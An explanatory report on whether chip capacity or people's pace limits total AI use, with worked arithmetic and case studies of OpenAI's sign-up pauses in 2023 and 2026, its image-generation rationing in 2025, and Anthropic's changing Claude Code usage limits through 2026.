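# Inference computing capacity as a limit on total AI use

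## Two possible limits on total AI use: people's pace and computing capacity

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer in a chat, a picture, or one step of a longer task. Training, the computation that creates the model, ends after weeks or months, whereas inference uses computing power each time somebody makes a request. Inference takes place on specialised chips in data centres. Inference capacity is the most output that all users together can get from AI at any moment, and it depends on how many of these chips exist and how much each can do per second.

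It is less clear whether computing capacity restrains anyone. People have limited time to question a model and read its answers, and they could reach that limit long before they run out of computing capacity. Which limit they reach first matters to a larger dispute about how fast AI can change things while people stay in charge of it.

### Tokens, chips, agents and rate limits

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token is about four characters or three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. The user's text supplies the input tokens, and the model's reply consists of output tokens. Some models also write reasoning tokens, rough working that the user never sees but that OpenAI bills as output, so a short reply can take far more computing than its length suggests. The context length is the number of tokens a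 model must take into account while it answers, including earlier conversation and attached files.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, divides inference into two stages. The chips first process the whole input at once, then generate the output one token at a time, for many users at the same time. The first stage depends mostly on how fast the chips calculate, and the second mostly on how fast they move data in and out of memory.

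AI chips do many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and Google and Amazon design their own. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one chip running at full capacity needs about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, and the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on published specifications rather than measured performance, and it ignores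 memory speed, so two chips with the same rating can generate tokens at quite different rates during inference.

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps without a person prompting each one. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) contrasts agents with tools, such as autocomplete, which help with a task that a person performs. An agent accepts a goal, plans, works through the steps, often calls on other programs or agents, and returns candidate results for a person to review. An agent's user only has to start the first burst of computation and can then leave, while a tool's user has to start every one.

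Providers limit use through rate limits, which cap how much one user or customer may use in a given period. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a guide for software developers, describes caps on requests and tokens per minute or per day, and says they are there to stop abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on OpenAI's machines. In an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher and co-founder of Epoch AI, explained why subscriptions at a flat monthly price also need caps. A heavy user of an ordinary internet service costs the company little more than a light one, but someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much.

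### The argument from human pace

Suppose people stay in charge of every step. A person asks, the model answers, and the person reads the answer, checks it and decides what to do next. However quickly the model responds, the cycle can go no faster than the person. If all AI use worked this way, people's pace would limit how fast AI could drive change.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic model around this constraint. The cost of getting a machine to do a task keeps falling, while the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience, so the capacity to verify becomes the scarce resource. The paper cites the first AI products that sold widely (chat, images, short pieces of code), whose output a person can check in seconds. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) endorsed a colleague's simpler version of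 the argument, applied to software. A person can put only so many mistakes into a program in a day, but a crowd of agents has no such limit, and small errors pile up before anyone notices.

Human-paced use of AI has produced measurable but modest gains. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people who did the same tasks with and without AI. Those who handed the AI a single step, such as finding ideas for a logo, worked 24.3% faster than those without it. Those who used it to automate their work were 17.7% slower, because they spent their time instructing the AI and reviewing and debugging its output. Models have improved a great deal since, so the exact percentages probably no longer hold. The slowdown is still instructive because people in those cases remained the bottleneck after delegating the work, since they had to check it.

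All of this assumes that people stay in charge, and that assumption is shaky. Catalini and his co-authors call the arrangement unstable because a firm that skips the checking keeps the gains, while much of the risk falls on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges a "human in the loop" often impractical, for instance in chat applications with millions of users, where decisions come too quickly. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) proposes a looser form of control, in which agents slow down or stop at points where a person can still influence a consequential decision and run freely between them. People would keep some control, but most of the computation would happen at the machine's speed. The strict argument from human pace therefore covers only the case where a person takes part in each step.

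Some writers want that case to be the rule. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay Keep The Future Human, which opposes building AI that could replace people, says humans should be "deeply and centrally involved" in what AI systems do. It would rely on the "millions of humans whose genius AI can help bring out" rather than a data centre full of digital geniuses. The chapter accepts that cures for diseases would then come later, and considers this a real drawback.

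But those millions also weaken the argument, because human pace limits how fast each person goes through the cycle, not how many people go through it at once. If a hundred million office workers each got through their tasks a quarter faster, the effect would resemble hiring some 25 million more, even though nobody worked faster than they could read. Some changes would still be slow, since a two-year drug trial lasts two years however many people work on it. But much other work, including software, paperwork and fraud, is easy to divide among many people. The same chapter of Keep The Future Human raises the concern that even tool AI is arriving suddenly, with little time for society to adapt.

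One reply to this objection is that all those people share the same stock of hardware. If it cannot serve them all at once, computing capacity would limit total use even where human pace does not, and no one would have to design or enforce that limit. This may not be true, but it can be checked with arithmetic.

### The two sides of the inequality

Count total use over some period, say a day, in tokens. It can exceed neither of two products:

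- **(a) the people's side:** users × hours of use × tokens per hour
- **(b) the chips' side:** chips × tokens per chip per second × seconds in the period

Total AI use can't exceed the smaller of two limits, people's pace and computing capacity. If people want to use AI as much as their time allows, total use equals the smaller limit. It can fall below both because of price or lack of interest.

The lower of the two limits determines total AI use, so only raising that limit increases the total. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on software development, cites the British textile industry, where faster weaving made yarn the constraint. Adding looms at that point would not have produced more cloth.

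On a hypothetical island, 1,000 residents each use AI for two hours a day at 10,000 tokens an hour, for a total of 20 million tokens a day. The island's data centre has two chips that can each produce 500 tokens a second, or 86.4 million a day together. People are therefore the limit on total use, and the chips are needed for less than a quarter of the day. A third chip would not increase total use, but another 1,000 residents would double it.

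Now each resident starts one agent, which runs day and night at ten tokens a second. The residents' demand rises to 864 million tokens a day, ten times what the chips can produce, so total use stops at 86.4 million. A third chip would raise it by half, while new residents would only lengthen the queue. Demand rose with the same people and the same hours in their day because an agent's hours of use don't require anyone's attention.

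For this reason, neither product has a fixed value. Epoch AI has estimated that a worker who thinks at about 380 words a minute for eight hours processes about 240,000 tokens a day, or 30,000 an hour. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. One human request can therefore generate far more text than the person could read. Output per chip also varies, depending on the model and the context length. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 runs from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second, a fortyfold range for the same hardware.

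Heim says in the Scientific American interview that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the world needs close to a hundred times the computing power. Growth in users and growth in intensity multiply, so two increases that each look manageable can together exceed what the chips can handle. On the island before the agents came, the same growth would have raised demand from 20 million tokens a day to 2 billion, about 23 times what the two chips can deliver. Computing capacity can therefore limit AI use even without agents, if enough people use AI heavily enough. Whether people have enough attention to use it that heavily without agents is a separate question.

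### Three things called a ceiling

When people say that AI has reached a limit on computing power, they may mean a brief shortage at one company, the most that all the world's chips could produce in a year, or a limit that someone has set on purpose. The first is by far the easiest to observe, but it doesn't prove either of the others.

Suppose the islanders, still without agents, use AI only between eight and ten in the evening. They want 10 million tokens an hour, but the two chips can produce only 3.6 million, so most requests fail or wait, and the residents complain of a shortage. The chips are idle for the other 22 hours, and over the whole day the island has more than four times the capacity it needs. The residents could end the shortage without new chips by spreading out their use.

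Real companies have further reasons to run short of chips while the world as a whole does not. Heim notes that inference peaks when everyone is awake. Data centres are also so expensive that a company tries to build only what it will need. It cannot forecast that exactly, so one company may build too little while a rival has chips to spare. Companies also divide their chips between serving customers and research and development, and Heim cites reports that about 60% go to research. Such a company could serve more people tomorrow if it were willing to delay its next model. It could also ease the shortage by raising prices or sending simple questions to a smaller model. So when users of Claude or ChatGPT run into limits, as they have repeatedly, the company evidently has too few chips for its customers at that hour, at those prices and with that division of its chips. Estimating the world's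 yearly capacity requires counting the chips, because these limits don't measure it.

Such a shortage is also not a limit on total AI use in the third sense. Nobody chose its level, and the company that has the shortage wants it to end. In the meantime, customers can wait for a quieter hour or go to a competitor. A rate limit looks more like a deliberate ceiling because a company sets it, but it applies to each customer separately and normally rises as the customer pays more. Under OpenAI's rules for developers, an organisation that has bought $5 of credit may use up to $500 worth a month, and one that has bought $500 in total may use up to $200,000 worth. There is no cap on the number of organisations. OpenAI's software returns one error code when a customer has exceeded its own limit and a different one when the model is overloaded.

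An aggregate throttle is a way to hold down use across all users together. Someone would have to choose a total and have the power to enforce it on every large owner of chips. The island's council could forbid the data centre to produce more than 15 million tokens a day, and that limit would apply however many chips the island bought. Capacity alone doesn't guarantee a fixed limit. By the count in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a single year, so a total that is impossible this year may be well within reach the next.

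## OpenAI's shortages of 2023, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has publicly run short of computing capacity three times, in November 2023, March 2025 and September 2026. It has disclosed its capacity at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Capacity grew 9.5-fold over those two years, yet OpenAI again had to turn paying customers away in 2026. ChatGPT's users and revenue grew quickly over the same years, so the limit the company kept reaching was not fixed.

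### November 2023: no new Plus subscribers

In November 2023, use of ChatGPT jumped after OpenAI held DevDay, its first conference for software developers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, paused new sign-ups for ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, explaining that the surge "has exceeded our capacity" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*).

Plus subscribers paid for access at peak times, faster replies and early access to new features. Such a plan depends largely on computing capacity at the busiest time of day. Once that capacity is fully used, each new subscription makes it harder to give existing subscribers what they paid for. People without a subscription could still use the free version.

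Some of the people OpenAI turned away tried to get access through existing accounts. According to Gizchina's *OpenAI reopens ChatGPT Plus subscription*, subscribers rented out their accounts on eBay for at least $10 a month, and one account with an invitation code sold for £428, about two years' worth of subscription fees. A single sale is little evidence of how many people were waiting, but the rentals show a weakness in OpenAI's method of limiting the number of accounts, since a renter could make heavy use of an account that its owner hardly used.

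By 12 December, after a pause of roughly a month, OpenAI was inviting people to subscribe again, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now sending invites for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (2023). It later reopened the plan. Inviting people in batches let OpenAI add load gradually and stop if the system had trouble handling it.

### March 2025: the image generator, day by day

Demand for image generation caused the second shortage. On 25 March 2025, OpenAI added an image generator based on its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT. It produced more realistic images than the company's earlier tool and was better at putting readable text in them. OpenAI had announced it for all users, including free users, but *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) reported that the company soon had to withdraw the offer to free users temporarily.

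Over the next few days users filled social media with pictures of people, animals and historical events in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. Altman changed his profile picture to one in the same style.

On Thursday 27 March Altman wrote that "our GPUs are melting", referring to graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. He said OpenAI would temporarily limit image generation while it worked to make the process more efficient. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral image-generation AI is 'melting' OpenAI's GPUs*, noted that Altman did not say what the new limits were. Altman also said that free users, who were still waiting for the tool, would "soon" be able to generate up to three images a day.

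New users kept joining after the announcement. On Monday 31 March, Altman posted that ChatGPT had gained a million users in the previous hour. In the post, which TechSpot printed, he recalled that the original launch, 26 months earlier by his count, had brought in a million users in five days. The rate in that one hour was therefore 120 times as high. ChatGPT had trouble handling the load at one point, and Altman described "biblical demand" and asked users to "please chill on generating images". By Tuesday 1 April, the site was running normally.

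A recovery that quick cannot have come from new data centres, which take far longer to build. More money would not have helped in time either. OpenAI closed a $40 billion funding round that same week, at the time the largest private technology deal on record, and still had to ration image generation. The quick remedies were to get more images out of each chip, which Altman said the company was working on, to move chips over from other work, or to wait for demand to fall as the fad faded. Probably all three played a part.

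The planned allowance of three images a day for each free user would have done little to limit total use, because the total also depended on the number of users. If the million people who joined in that one hour had all been on the free plan and used their full allowance, they alone would have requested three million images a day, and another hour like it would have added three million more. Halving the allowance would have saved nothing if the number of users then doubled. To keep the total constant, OpenAI would have had to cut each person's allowance whenever somebody new signed up.

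The March shortage, in which agents played little part, also bears on the argument from human pace. People typed a request, looked at the picture, and perhaps asked for another. Checking a picture takes only a second or two, and a great many people wanted one in the same week. Even at the pace at which people could ask and look, their requests overloaded one of the largest AI companies in the world for a few days.

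### September 2026: GPT-6 Astra and the $200 plan

By the third shortage, people were using ChatGPT differently. One of the main features of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, is "computer use", in which the model operates a desktop much as a person would, filling in forms and moving through web pages, but far faster. It also uses up a subscriber's allowance more quickly than OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of this use goes through Codex, for programming, and Work, for office tasks such as building a presentation. A person can start such a task and leave it running.

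OpenAI at first gave Astra only to a handful of enterprise customers while it added capacity, then opened it to paying users in general. The delay gave OpenAI less than a week. On Wednesday 9 September Thibault Sottiaux, who leads product for ChatGPT and Codex, called demand "unprecedented" and warned that OpenAI might have to pause new Pro subscriptions for a while. On Thursday it paused new sign-ups and upgrades to the $200 version of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive plan for individuals, but left existing subscriptions unchanged.

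Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*, reports that customers could still buy the $100 Pro plan, the cheaper Plus and Go plans, enterprise accounts, and access to the API, which developers pay for by the token. Sottiaux described the pause as the "smallest step" that would keep access as broad as possible. Constantin distinguishes it from an earlier pause in August, when OpenAI held Astra back because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. More chips would not have changed that decision, which was about safety.

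The $200 plan offered 20 times the usage of Plus for ten times the price. A new subscriber who used the full allowance therefore put as much load on the chips as 20 Plus subscribers who used all of theirs, and paid half as much per unit of usage. Sottiaux said that this plan strained the systems most. By closing it to new subscribers, OpenAI could avoid a lot of new load while disappointing relatively few people.

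*OpenAI призупиняє підписки Pro через попит на Astra* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not say how long the pause would last or how many people had been signing up each day. It also reports that the company had raised Codex usage limits only a month before. OpenAI evidently did not see the shortage coming in August, or thought it could cope.

Sottiaux later announced that the plan would reopen on 30 September, according to *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026). But OpenAI's help page *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* listed it as open again on 29 September, 19 days after the pause began. The company held its 2026 developer conference the same day.

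The plan returned with about half the former allowance for new subscribers, measured by what the same usage would cost through the API. OpenAI argued that the cut was less severe than it looked because two newly released, cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, made each dollar of allowance go further. A subscriber who kept using Astra at an unchanged price would still get only about half as much usage. OpenAI also dropped a rule limiting how much of the allowance a subscriber could use in any five hours. Existing subscribers were to move to the lower allowance after 29 October.

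OpenAI presented the cut as a reflection of more efficient models, but it looks at least as much like a price correction. Halving the allowance from 20 times that of Plus to ten times, at ten times the price, would have removed the discount for heavy users. On the same day, less than three weeks after it had stopped selling its heaviest plan for lack of capacity, OpenAI launched a heavier one at $500. The new plan has a speed setting called Ultrafast, which *'A new renaissance of creativity'* (Constantin, 2026) describes as OpenAI's fastest tier. Ultrafast uses up the included allowance at eight times the standard rate.

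After existing subscribers complained, Sottiaux cancelled their cut on 29 October, before it took effect, and announced that OpenAI was doubling limits on the Pro plans (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). According to a later version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, the $100 and $500 plans received twice their previous allowance for Work and Codex. On the $200 plan, only the lower allowance doubled, which brought newer subscribers level with older ones. Seven weeks after the pause began, the $200 plan was on sale at the same price and with the same allowance as before.

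It is unclear how much of this reversal came from new capacity. OpenAI may have had more chips by then, or models that needed less computing, or it may have decided that placating angry customers was worth the extra computing. Many subscribers also never use their full allowance, so doubling the limits need not have doubled use. But OpenAI could hardly have doubled the limits on its heaviest plans overnight without spare chips, so the September shortage must have eased a good deal by late October.

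OpenAI has since kept changing the form of its limits. From December 2026, ChatGPT, Work and Codex share a single allowance on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, counted in tokens instead of messages, according to *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026). Advanced models and complex tasks use up more of it. Tokens reflect the work the chips do much more closely than messages, because a message limit counts a question about the weather the same as an hour of programming. Quick replies in what OpenAI calls Instant chat don't count toward the allowance, which suggests that ordinary conversation no longer worries the company.

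### From 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI states its capacity as electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. It rents nearly all of its chips from other companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

The first shortage therefore came when OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity. If capacity grew steadily through 2025, it was around 0.8 gigawatts during the image craze, four times as much. By September 2026 it was presumably well above 1.9 gigawatts. In both later shortages, demand had caught up with a much larger stock of chips.

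Gigawatts are only a rough guide to how many tokens or images a company can produce. They cover all of its computing, including research and the training of new models, so they don't show how much capacity is available to customers. They also don't reflect improvements in chips. Epoch AI estimates that the sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, will have over 9 gigawatts when complete, enough to power chips equivalent to 20 million H100s. A current chip uses about 1,000 watts, so 9 gigawatts can power at most nine million chips, and each would have to do the work of more than two H100s. Better chips and more efficient models have probably made OpenAI's output grow faster than its electricity use.

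OpenAI's revenue grew almost exactly in step with power. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports revenue of $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, or about $10 billion a year per gigawatt. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, emphasized the parallel in a post on the company's website, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). Briefly's *OpenAI is still figuring out how to make money* quotes her conclusion that with more computing power, customers would have adopted OpenAI's products faster and paid more for them.

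If Friar is right, capacity held OpenAI back for most of those two years, and the three famous shortages were only the times when outsiders could see it. A company short of chips can avoid closing a plan by taking steps that don't make the news, such as leaving out a feature, releasing a smaller model, setting usage allowances low from the start, or not advertising.

The figures do not prove that capacity drove revenue, because the two would also rise together if customers came first and OpenAI then rented chips to serve them. OpenAI's finance chief, who needs investors to pay for data centres, has an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that capacity came first. Most likely the influence ran both ways, since OpenAI could not have served ten times the business on its 2023 chips, and nobody would have financed the 2025 chips without that business. Either way, the parallel rise is hard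 to reconcile with a fixed ceiling. Capacity may well have slowed growth, but the business still roughly tripled each year.

OpenAI plans to continue expanding at a similar pace. In an April 2026 memo to investors, it forecast 30 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 (Quartz, 2026). That month it also reported having signed contracts for 10 gigawatts in the United States, a goal it had originally set for 2029, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). Contracted capacity can't serve requests until it is operating, however, and when Epoch AI surveyed the seven Stargate sites, the most advanced, in Abilene, Texas, was operating at an estimated 0.6 gigawatts. OpenAI expects capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, for example, would mean growth of 2.5 times a year,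 a little slower than before.

### Delays, caps and closed plans

A company short of chips cannot quickly get many more, so it has to reduce demand or get more output from each chip. OpenAI tried several ways to limit demand, and they had different effects on total use.

A company can limit use by delaying a release, as OpenAI did with free access to the image generator in 2025 and with the first days of Astra in 2026. During the delay, the new product adds no load, although people waiting for it can still use the old ones. Once it is released, they all start using it, perhaps more eagerly because they had to wait. Neither delay prevented a shortage, and total use almost certainly kept growing in both cases. Delay is the only one of these methods that could in principle keep use of a new model at zero, but only for as long as the company is willing to earn nothing from the model.

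The cap on images in March 2025 worked differently because it limited a product people were already using. It must have reduced the number of images some users made, since that was its purpose. The total number of images may have levelled off for some days near the most that OpenAI's chips could produce. But people could still chat and write code, and four days after Altman announced the cap, ChatGPT was adding a million users an hour. Sign-ups don't measure computation, so they can't show whether total use rose or fell, but it would be odd if it had fallen in the week of ChatGPT's greatest rush of new users.

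Closing a plan to new subscribers has the mildest effect on use. During the pauses of 2023 and 2026, existing subscribers kept their access and could even use more than before, up to their allowance. Growth in the heaviest kind of use probably slowed for a few weeks. A fall in total use in September 2026 looks very unlikely, because OpenAI had removed nothing that people were already using. OpenAI's finance chief spoke of over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users around June, according to Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, and by 29 September the company reported 1.2 billion. These figures are only a rough check, since most of the increase may have come before the pause and one person with several agents can use more computing than hundreds of people who chat. Users of Work and Codex seem to have caused most of the strain, although they numbered just over 35 million a week, only about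 3% as many as used ChatGPT.

A sceptic could doubt that there was a shortage of chips. A post about melting GPUs is good advertising, and closing a plan to new subscribers makes people want it more. The heaviest subscribers may also have cost OpenAI more than the flat $200 a month they paid, which would have given it a reason to stop taking them on even if it had chips to spare. The API stayed open throughout the September pause, so OpenAI was still selling Astra to new customers who paid for every token. This is more consistent with OpenAI having run out of capacity to sell at a discount than with it having run out altogether.

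But the publicity explanation doesn't fit the facts very well. OpenAI stopped selling its most expensive individual plan one week after its biggest launch of the year, when rivals would have gladly taken those customers, and in March 2025 ChatGPT had trouble keeping up with demand. The price explanation is more convincing, but it doesn't rule out a shortage, because whether there is a shortage always depends on the price. The three episodes are good evidence that capacity can limit use during a popular launch, at the prices OpenAI chose to charge.

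How often OpenAI runs short of computing capacity depends on what it launches, because a new release can either worsen a shortage or ease it. Astra and the image generator increased demand faster than OpenAI could add chips. Sol and Luna, which followed Astra within weeks, had lower prices and helped OpenAI reopen the plan it had closed.

These shortages did not put a lasting cap on AI use, even at OpenAI, which always left some way to use more. Customers could still turn to the free version in 2023, to everything except pictures in March 2025, and to the API and every plan but one in September 2026. To hold total use down, OpenAI would have had to close all of these at once and keep them closed while customers left for its competitors. Its nearest competitor was Anthropic, which OpenAI's April 2026 memo had described as also short of computing power.

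## Anthropic's usage limits on Claude, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic responded to chip shortages by changing how much each subscriber could use, rather than closing plans to new subscribers as OpenAI did. It changed these limits at least five times between August 2025 and September 2026, usually with a public announcement. The changes show fairly well when the company was short of chips and which customers had to use less.

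### Five-hour windows, weekly caps and tokens per minute

Most of the changes concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can read a software project, edit its files and test the result with little supervision. It comes with flat-rate subscriptions, including Pro and the more expensive Max. *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026) describes two allowances that run independently. One starts with the subscriber's first message, lasts five hours, and limits short bursts of intense use. The other covers seven days, resets at a fixed time, and limits sustained heavy use. A subscriber who uses up the five-hour allowance waits less than five hours for it to reset, but one who uses up the weekly allowance may have to wait for days.

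Until August 2025, Claude Code had only the five-hour limit. A week contains almost 34 five-hour windows, and an agent, unlike a person, can work through all of them. A subscriber who left an agent running therefore got several times as much computing for the same monthly fee as one who stopped work in the evening.

Anthropic announced the weekly cap in late July 2025 and introduced it on 28 August. In an email to subscribers, reproduced in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, the company said it expected the cap to affect less than 5% of users, based on usage at the time. It complained of account sharing, reselling of access, and subscribers "running Claude 24/7 in the background". One customer on a $200 plan had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of the model, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2025). Even $20,000 would equal the monthly fees of 100 customers on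 that plan, though serving that customer presumably cost Anthropic less than the list price.

A cap that affects 5% of users can still save a lot of computing. If each of them used 20 times as much as an ordinary subscriber, they would account for about half of all use. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* reports that there were two weekly caps, one for all models together and one for Claude Opus 4, the largest. Anthropic estimated that subscribers would get 40 to 80 hours a week with Sonnet 4, a smaller model, depending on their project and settings. A programmer who works office hours would seldom reach an 80-hour cap. One agent running without a break would reach it in less than four days, and several would reach it sooner.

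Developers who pay by the token have per-minute limits much like OpenAI's. According to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, new customers start in Tier 1, the lowest, and all recent versions of Opus share one limit, so a customer can't get more by spreading requests across them. In early 2026, the Tier 1 limit for Opus was 30,000 input tokens a minute, which still allowed a customer to send about 1.3 billion in a month.

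### March 2026: the squeeze at peak hours

Scientific American reported that some of Claude's heaviest users posted screenshots in late March 2026 showing they had reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic had told subscribers that sessions would use up their allowance faster at peak hours. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) gives the peak hours as 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, or 30 of the 168 hours in a week, when it is morning in the United States and afternoon in western Europe.

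Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, called the change "frustrating" and said the company had improved efficiency to soften its effect. The Letter Two's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) compared Anthropic to a utility that asks residents to save power to avoid a blackout. The comparison fits because neither company can easily store what it sells, so chips left idle at 3 a.m. don't add capacity at 10 a.m.

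The islanders could end their evening shortage by spreading out their use, and sometimes a small shift is enough. Suppose a company's chips can do 100 units of work an hour, and customers want 120 units an hour during the week's 30 peak hours and 60 during the other 138. Total demand for the week is only 71% of what the chips could do, but the company has to turn away a sixth of the work at peak hours. If customers moved 600 units out of the peak, about 5% of the week's demand, the company could serve everyone. It could also buy enough chips to meet the peak, but even more of them would then sit idle at night.

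Agents make it easier to move work out of peak hours. A programmer who needs an answer before a meeting can't wait until evening, but one who wants an agent to rewrite a large program can start it before going to bed. Anthropic gave subscribers a reason to wait by making their allowance run out faster at peak hours.

Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars*. Some of the chips used to serve customers during the day can therefore be used to train models at night, when there is spare capacity. Customers who move their work to the night may then compete with Anthropic's researchers for those chips.

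Anthropic also stopped some third-party tools from using its flat-rate subscriptions, though users of those tools could still pay for Claude by the token. The best known of these tools was OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people connect to a model of their choice. Several weeks earlier, according to Scientific American, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had said that Anthropic had lowered a default setting for the model's thinking, which generally means the model uses fewer reasoning tokens.

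Engineering mistakes caused at least some of the poor performance that led many users to conclude Anthropic was also secretly rationing the quality of Claude's work. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had traced Claude Code's problems to three such mistakes and reset usage limits for all subscribers. Its executives had first attributed the problems to changes meant to make replies faster and address complaints about token use. Not every complaint from that spring should therefore be treated as evidence of a chip shortage. But Anthropic had announced that users would reach their limits faster at peak hours, and a company with chips to spare would have had little reason to impose this.

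Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later attributed the shortage to a forecasting error. In remarks quoted by MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, he said the company had planned for tenfold growth per year, but revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. If that rate compounds, usage tripled in three months, while the plan allowed for an increase of about 80%. Demand at the end of March would then have been roughly 1.7 times what Anthropic had prepared for.

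Amodei did not buy more computing power because he thought a company that bought too much could go bankrupt if demand fell short. He said there was "no hedge on earth" against that risk. Axios reported that he would rather lose some customers temporarily than overbuy.

### Rationing instead of higher prices

A flat-rate plan works when light users subsidize heavy ones, and agents make the gap in usage between them much wider than chat does. An agent often rereads much of the project at each step, so its user may consume hundreds of times as much computing as a subscriber who pays the same fee and asks a few questions a day.

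Anthropic could have raised the fee instead of limiting use. In the Scientific American interview, Heim said he expects companies to raise prices eventually, but that for now they prefer rate limits "so everybody gets the experience". Companies probably have self-interested reasons too, since a higher fee would drive away light users, who cause almost none of the strain on capacity and whose fees help pay for everyone else. A company can also apply limits only at certain hours and relax them as soon as new chips arrive.

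Competition makes both raising prices and rationing use risky. When Anthropic tightened its limits at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own, according to Axios. A smaller allowance at the same fee raises the price per token for subscribers who always use their full allowance, and they are the ones most likely to compare offers.

Most of Anthropic's business didn't depend on these allowances. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who paid for what they used. Extra tokens bring in more money from these customers but none from flat-rate subscribers, so a company short of chips has an obvious reason to cut back the flat-rate plans first.

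Anthropic lowered some prices while capacity was tight. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that price cuts on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million. New versions may need less computing per token, and Kahn notes that Anthropic offers discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Still, a company that charged as much as the shortage allowed would not have made these reductions. Anthropic seems to have cared more about keeping large customers than about using price to reduce demand.

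### May 2026: the Colossus 1 agreement

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that this would give it more than 300 megawatts of new capacity within the month, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. That is about one and a half times OpenAI's total computing capacity at the end of 2023, and about a sixth of its capacity at the end of 2025.

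The same day, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise subscribers. It ended the reduction at peak hours for Pro and Max, and raised the per-minute limits for developers who use its Opus models. MindStudio gives the new limits on input tokens:

| Developer tier | Input tokens per minute before | Input tokens per minute after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
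| Tier 1 | 30,000 | 500,000 | about 17 times |
| Tier 2 | 450,000 | 2,000,000 | 4.4 times |
| Tier 3 | 800,000 | 5,000,000 | about 6 times |
| Tier 4 | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 5 times |

MindStudio reports that the Tier 1 limit on output tokens also rose, from 8,000 to 80,000 a minute. The smallest customers gained the most, and the change matters particularly for agents. An agent working on a 100,000-token project could not have sent all of it to Opus in one minute under the old Tier 1 input limit, but could send it five times under the new one. These limits apply to each customer separately, so the increase doesn't mean that Anthropic could serve 17 times as many tokens in total.

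SpaceX could hand over so many chips so quickly because they were already installed. The company had rushed to build Colossus 1 and its larger neighbour, Colossus II, for its own AI unit, xAI, but Musk said it did not need all of the capacity, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Anthropic's other large agreements were much slower to deliver capacity. Amazon was to provide nearly one gigawatt by the end of 2026, and five gigawatts from Google and Broadcom would start to arrive only in 2027.

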